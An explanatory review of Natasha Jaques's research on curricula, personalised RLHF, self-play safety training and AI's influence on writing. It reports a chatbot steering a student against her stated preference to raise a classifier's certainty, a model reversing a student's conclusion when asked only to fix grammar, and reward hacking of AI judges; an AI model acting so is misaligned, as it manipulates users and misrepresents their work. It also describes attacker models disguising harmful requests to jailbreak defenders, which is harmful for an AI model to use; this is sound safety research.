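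PAIRED has not held up well in a recent comparison. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots. The original PAIRED reached the top group only on the robot Spot, where all the methods scored within 3.8 percentage points of one another on the main set of random terrains. On the robot Go1, PAIRED solved 28.9% of those terrains, compared with 34.9% for domain randomisation, 61.6% for random but easy training terrain, and 64.0% for the best method. ACCEL was in the top group in 11 of 20 comparisons, and a standard robotics curriculum, which raises the difficulty as the robot succeeds, was in the top group in 13. The choice of training environments clearly matters, but using a designer trained by RL looks like an unreliable way to choose them.

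### Cross-environment Cooperation

Varied environments can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that uses regret to choose the environment and the other player together. At the University of Washington, Jaques and her co-authors tried a simpler method for cooperative games. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), they varied only the environment and used self-play, in which a model trains with copies or versions of itself.

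Agents trained through self-play usually coordinate poorly with partners they haven't trained with. Suppose a red agent and a blue agent earn a reward for standing on different green squares, one at the top of a grid and one at the bottom. A pair trained together may settle on red going up and blue going down. That works every time, so neither agent has a reason to try anything else. If the red agent is then paired with a blue agent that learned the opposite convention, both go up and earn nothing.

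The usual remedy is to train an agent with a large population of different partners. The agent may then learn to go wherever its partner doesn't, but only on the grid it knows. Cross-environment Cooperation (CEC) instead moves the agents and the green squares at the start of every game, so a fixed habit such as "red goes up" stops working. On a layout it hadn't trained on, CEC scored 0.931 with new partners, where perfect play would score 0.955. It significantly outperformed ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains with a population of partners.

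The larger test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver food in a small kitchen. The team wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. It creates them at random, without a designer seeking high regret, but puts essential objects within reach. The team left the game's five standard layouts out of CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

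On the five standard kitchens, CEC scored higher on average with new AI partners than methods trained on those kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, FCP scored zero every time, as did E3T, the leading method for cooperating in a single kitchen. Extra training on one kitchen improved CEC's performance there but made it worse in new ones.

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two difficult standard kitchens. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, which had the advantage of training in those kitchens. People nevertheless rated CEC the most enjoyable partner, the best at adapting to them and the least frustrating. It also collided with them least often. The version of CEC with extra training significantly outperformed E3T on the combined ratings.

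Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may lose points by adapting to people who are playing badly and getting out of their way. This explanation fits both the lower scores and the higher ratings, though the study did not test it directly.

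## The Social RL lab and the work at Google DeepMind

The Social Reinforcement Learning lab studies interactions among AI agents, as in Cross-environment Cooperation, and between AI and people. It now works mostly with language models. Judging by their titles, three of the six papers the lab lists for 2024 are about language models, as are at least ten of the 14 for 2026. The lab still uses some older methods. SPIRAL, one of the 2026 papers, uses self-play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to improve language models' reasoning.

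According to Schmidt Sciences, Jaques's AI2050 project has three goals: AI should suit each user's needs, respond safely to any input, and change its users' behaviour as little as possible. She plans to simulate how people might adapt to AI by training language models that adapt to one another. The lab was working on the first goal before the fellowship.

### Users who disagree

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices. It usually assumes that a person picks reply A over reply B with probability

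p = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies. Suppose half of all users like short answers and half like long ones. Each user gives the preferred kind a reward of 2 and the other kind 0, and so picks the preferred kind 88% of the time. In the pooled data, short answers win half the comparisons. The reward model that fits this best gives both kinds the same reward, although no user is indifferent. If 70% of users liked short answers, the model would favour short answers for everyone.

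In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) added a hidden variable, z, to the reward model. This variable is a list of numbers representing what makes one user's preferences differ from another's. An encoder network estimates z from a few of the user's past choices, and the reward model uses z and the text to score a reply. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) requires data on which choices came from the same person, but not on which group that person belongs to.

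In the example, z only has to represent whether the user likes short answers. The table shows how quickly a user's choices make this clear.

| Short answers chosen so far | Chance that the user likes short answers | Predicted chance of choosing short next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 88% |

These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, which VPL's encoder learns to approximate. Training rewards the encoder for helping to predict the user's choices. It also penalises the KL divergence between the encoder's estimate of z and a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

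Choices don't reveal the scale of rewards, so VPL may learn much larger rewards for some users than for others, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore tried replacing each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data. This improved the results in a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to reach different goals. The robot could also learn a user's preference from half as many answers if it asked the most informative questions.

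For language models, the team measured how often the reward model predicted a user's choice correctly.

| Test | Language model | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite pets, disagreements only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Helpfulness or honesty | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four different priorities | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

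All these users were simulated. In the last three rows, each user cares about particular qualities in a reply, such as honesty. The researchers removed comparisons that all users agreed on, so a single reward model could do little better than chance. Jaques shared the senior role on the paper with Abhishek Gupta.

VPL has done worse in later tests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it often makes no use of z and works like a single reward model. With four types of user, this happened at every setting they tried. In their main comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, VPL predicted 57.1% of choices, a single reward model 57.4%, and their method 62.2%. They suggest that the text of the replies may already contain enough information for the reward model to predict choices. An encoder that produces the same estimate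 for every user can also incur no KL penalty. The original team had drawn each user's sample choices from a fixed pool of 16 or 100 questions, which may have made the users easier to tell apart.

### Asking users and describing them in words

VPL also needs a user's past choices before it can help. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a chatbot to learn about the user during the conversation. After each turn, a separate classifier estimates the user's type. The chatbot receives a bonus equal to the rise in the probability the classifier assigns to the correct type, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3. Over a whole conversation, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the starting one, so the chatbot gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. When the team rewarded the probability itself at every turn, conversations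 grew longer.

The team tested the chatbot as a teacher of simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the results. The chatbot beat a version without the bonus on personalisation in 75% of comparisons but lost on conversation quality in 60%. A version with a bonus based on the logarithm of the probability did better overall, winning 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality.

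In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2025), Nam, Wan and colleagues replaced VPL's list of numbers with a written summary of the user. One language model writes the summary from past conversations, and a reward model uses it to predict the user's choices. The summariser receives more reward when the prediction is better. The two models train in alternation, so the summariser learns which details are useful.

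With the smallest reward model, this method correctly predicted 69.4% of choices between helpfulness and honesty, compared with 58.4% for VPL and 58.1% for a single reward model. It also worked for unfamiliar preferences. After training on users who liked cats or dogs, it correctly predicted 93.7% of choices between birds and rabbits, while VPL did no better than chance.

The gains were much smaller with real people. Nam and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. Their method predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations with people it had trained on, compared with 59.8% for a single reward model, and did poorly on people it hadn't seen. When GPT-4o was given a summary, its replies to unseen users still beat its default replies 72% of the time. Another reward model, given what the users had said they wanted, judged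 the replies; the users themselves did not.

### Personalisation, flattery and manipulation

A system that knows what a user likes to hear could use this to flatter or manipulate them. Wan and colleagues saw a mild case of this in one version, where they rewarded the classifier's certainty whether or not it was right. The chatbot then pushed students towards hands-on activities, even one who had asked for stories, apparently because this made the classifier more certain. They fix this by rewarding accuracy instead, which works in a simulation because the researchers know each student's true type. For real users, that type isn't known.

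Nam and colleagues say users could read their own summary to see what information the system is using, and suggest exploring whether to let them edit or delete parts of it. These measures might expose a mistaken or intrusive profile, but they would not stop a chatbot from using an accurate one to flatter the user.

Neither answer addresses how success is measured. In the test of helpfulness against honesty, half the simulated users prefer the more helpful reply even when the other is more honest. A reward model that predicted these users perfectly would sometimes have to score the less honest reply higher. Predicting people's choices better is therefore not enough to meet the AI2050 goal of helping people without manipulating them.

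### Training an attacker and a defender together

Some users deliberately try to get harmful answers from language models. Developers usually look for attacks that work on a fixed model and then retrain the model to resist them, but by then attackers can switch to new attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker and the defender at the same time in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Jaques and Tim Althoff were the co-senior authors.

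A single language model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten request. A judge model then decides whether the request and the reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns points for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Because half the original requests are harmless, the defender can't win by refusing everything. Training also includes a KL penalty, with citations to Sequence Tutor and Jaques's chatbot study.

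Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium. A defender that refuses everything scores 0, so the defender's average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt gave the defender a lower score than that average, the attacker would switch to it. Every prompt must therefore give the defender at least 0, which Liu and colleagues count as safe.

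The guarantee assumes that a refusal always scores 0 and that the judge can be trusted. It also applies to a simpler game than the one the team trained on, which had extra rewards for things like formatting. The researchers acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, so the evidence for safety has to come from tests.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five models. "Examples" means that training also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general ability.

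| Training | Harmful replies to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with examples | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with examples | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play alone produced the safest model but badly damaged its general conversation. Adding the examples restored its conversation but made it somewhat less safe, though it was still clearly better than a model trained on fixed attacks. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

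The paper's headline figure, a safety improvement of up to 95%, matches Llama 3.1 8B's results on undisguised requests, where harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. An automated system that planned its attack over several turns succeeded much more often, 76 to 88% of the time against the three original Qwen models and 62 to 80% of the time after self-play.

The defender might also have learned to score well with its judge without becoming safer. To check, the team trained a model with a different judge. The original judge still rated it safer than the untrained model, which makes this explanation less likely.

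### How AI changes people's writing

The third AI2050 goal requires some way to measure AI's influence on its users. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), with Jaques as the last of seven authors, measured its influence on people's writing in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 45 had to write alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. In the second group, 27 relied on it heavily, while the other 28 used it mainly for information or advice, or did not use it to write at all.

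The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users also found their essays significantly less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

The experiment randomised access to AI but not how much people used it. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. The difference between heavy users and the control group is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the random assignment suggests.

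A second study avoids this problem by having people and AI revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from making general revisions to correcting only the grammar.

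The models' revisions all changed the meaning in a similar direction, and by more than the students' revisions, which made small changes in varied directions. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not yet outweigh the drawbacks, but Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

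Some of the expert feedback concerned content, so a model asked to correct only grammar received conflicting instructions. That is unlikely to explain the result, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without the feedback. However, all three models are among their companies' smaller ones, and larger or newer models may edit more faithfully.

The paper also compares reviews of about 9,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, each with one review that a detection tool classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Comparing reviews of the same submission rules out differences in quality between submissions, but reviewers who have AI write their reviews may also be more lenient themselves.

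### Views on AI's risks

In her July 2025 ICML workshop talk, *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, Jaques said that a truly effective language model must adapt to each user's preferences and style. Her published views on AI's wider risks, by contrast, are mostly positions she took jointly with others.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a 2026 position paper by Trivedi, Jaques and three colleagues, calls AI development solipsistic when it treats the world as something that will not react to the AI. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, improve it with a fixed reward model and test it on fixed benchmarks. Once they release it, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response, and the patterns it learned may no longer hold. Jaques and her colleagues argue that more capable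 systems make this worse, because the harder an AI exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

In one of their scenarios, rival booking systems reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Every system does its job, but diners can't get a table even though some are empty. They conclude that aligning each AI with its instructions is not enough. They want developers to test AI against opponents that adapt, to treat institutions as part of the design, and to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions.

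The conclusion depends largely on how Trivedi and colleagues define the extreme case, which is an AI that can predict everything except how the world will respond to its own release. A system that could also predict that response might avoid the problem. The researchers disagree mainly with developers who expect greater capability to produce cooperation by itself. Their examples of existing systems, such as pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating, show that competent systems can produce bad results together, but they are weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

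*Chasing Moving Targets* gives the argument some experimental support, since the model trained against a changing attacker became safer than the one trained on fixed attacks. But the judge stayed fixed throughout training, which is one of the practices the position paper criticises.

Jaques is also the seventh of 30 authors on *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), a preprint on the risks AI poses to how people form beliefs. The Social Reinforcement Learning lab lists it among its papers. Her co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. With so many authors, readers can learn little from the paper about where her views might differ from theirs.

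### Papers from Google DeepMind

Jaques's two jobs overlap in her published work. The curiosity reward paper, the writing study and the position paper all list both the University of Washington and Google DeepMind as her affiliations, and Yanming Wan worked on the curiosity reward as an intern at the company.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2025) is further from the Social Reinforcement Learning lab's usual subjects. The lab describes the robots as the first AI-controlled robots to play table tennis with people in real time. Jaques is one of 27 authors, and her name appears in a long alphabetical sequence, so its position doesn't indicate how much she contributed.

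*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a technical report with 11 authors, is closer to her earlier research. RLAIF is RL from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the people who judge outputs in RLHF. This is cheaper, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In debate, models argue against each other before the judge, so one can point out flaws in the other's answer that the judge might miss. The report's main finding is that training with debate reduces reward hacking, the problem Jaques first tackled with a KL penalty in *Sequence Tutor*.
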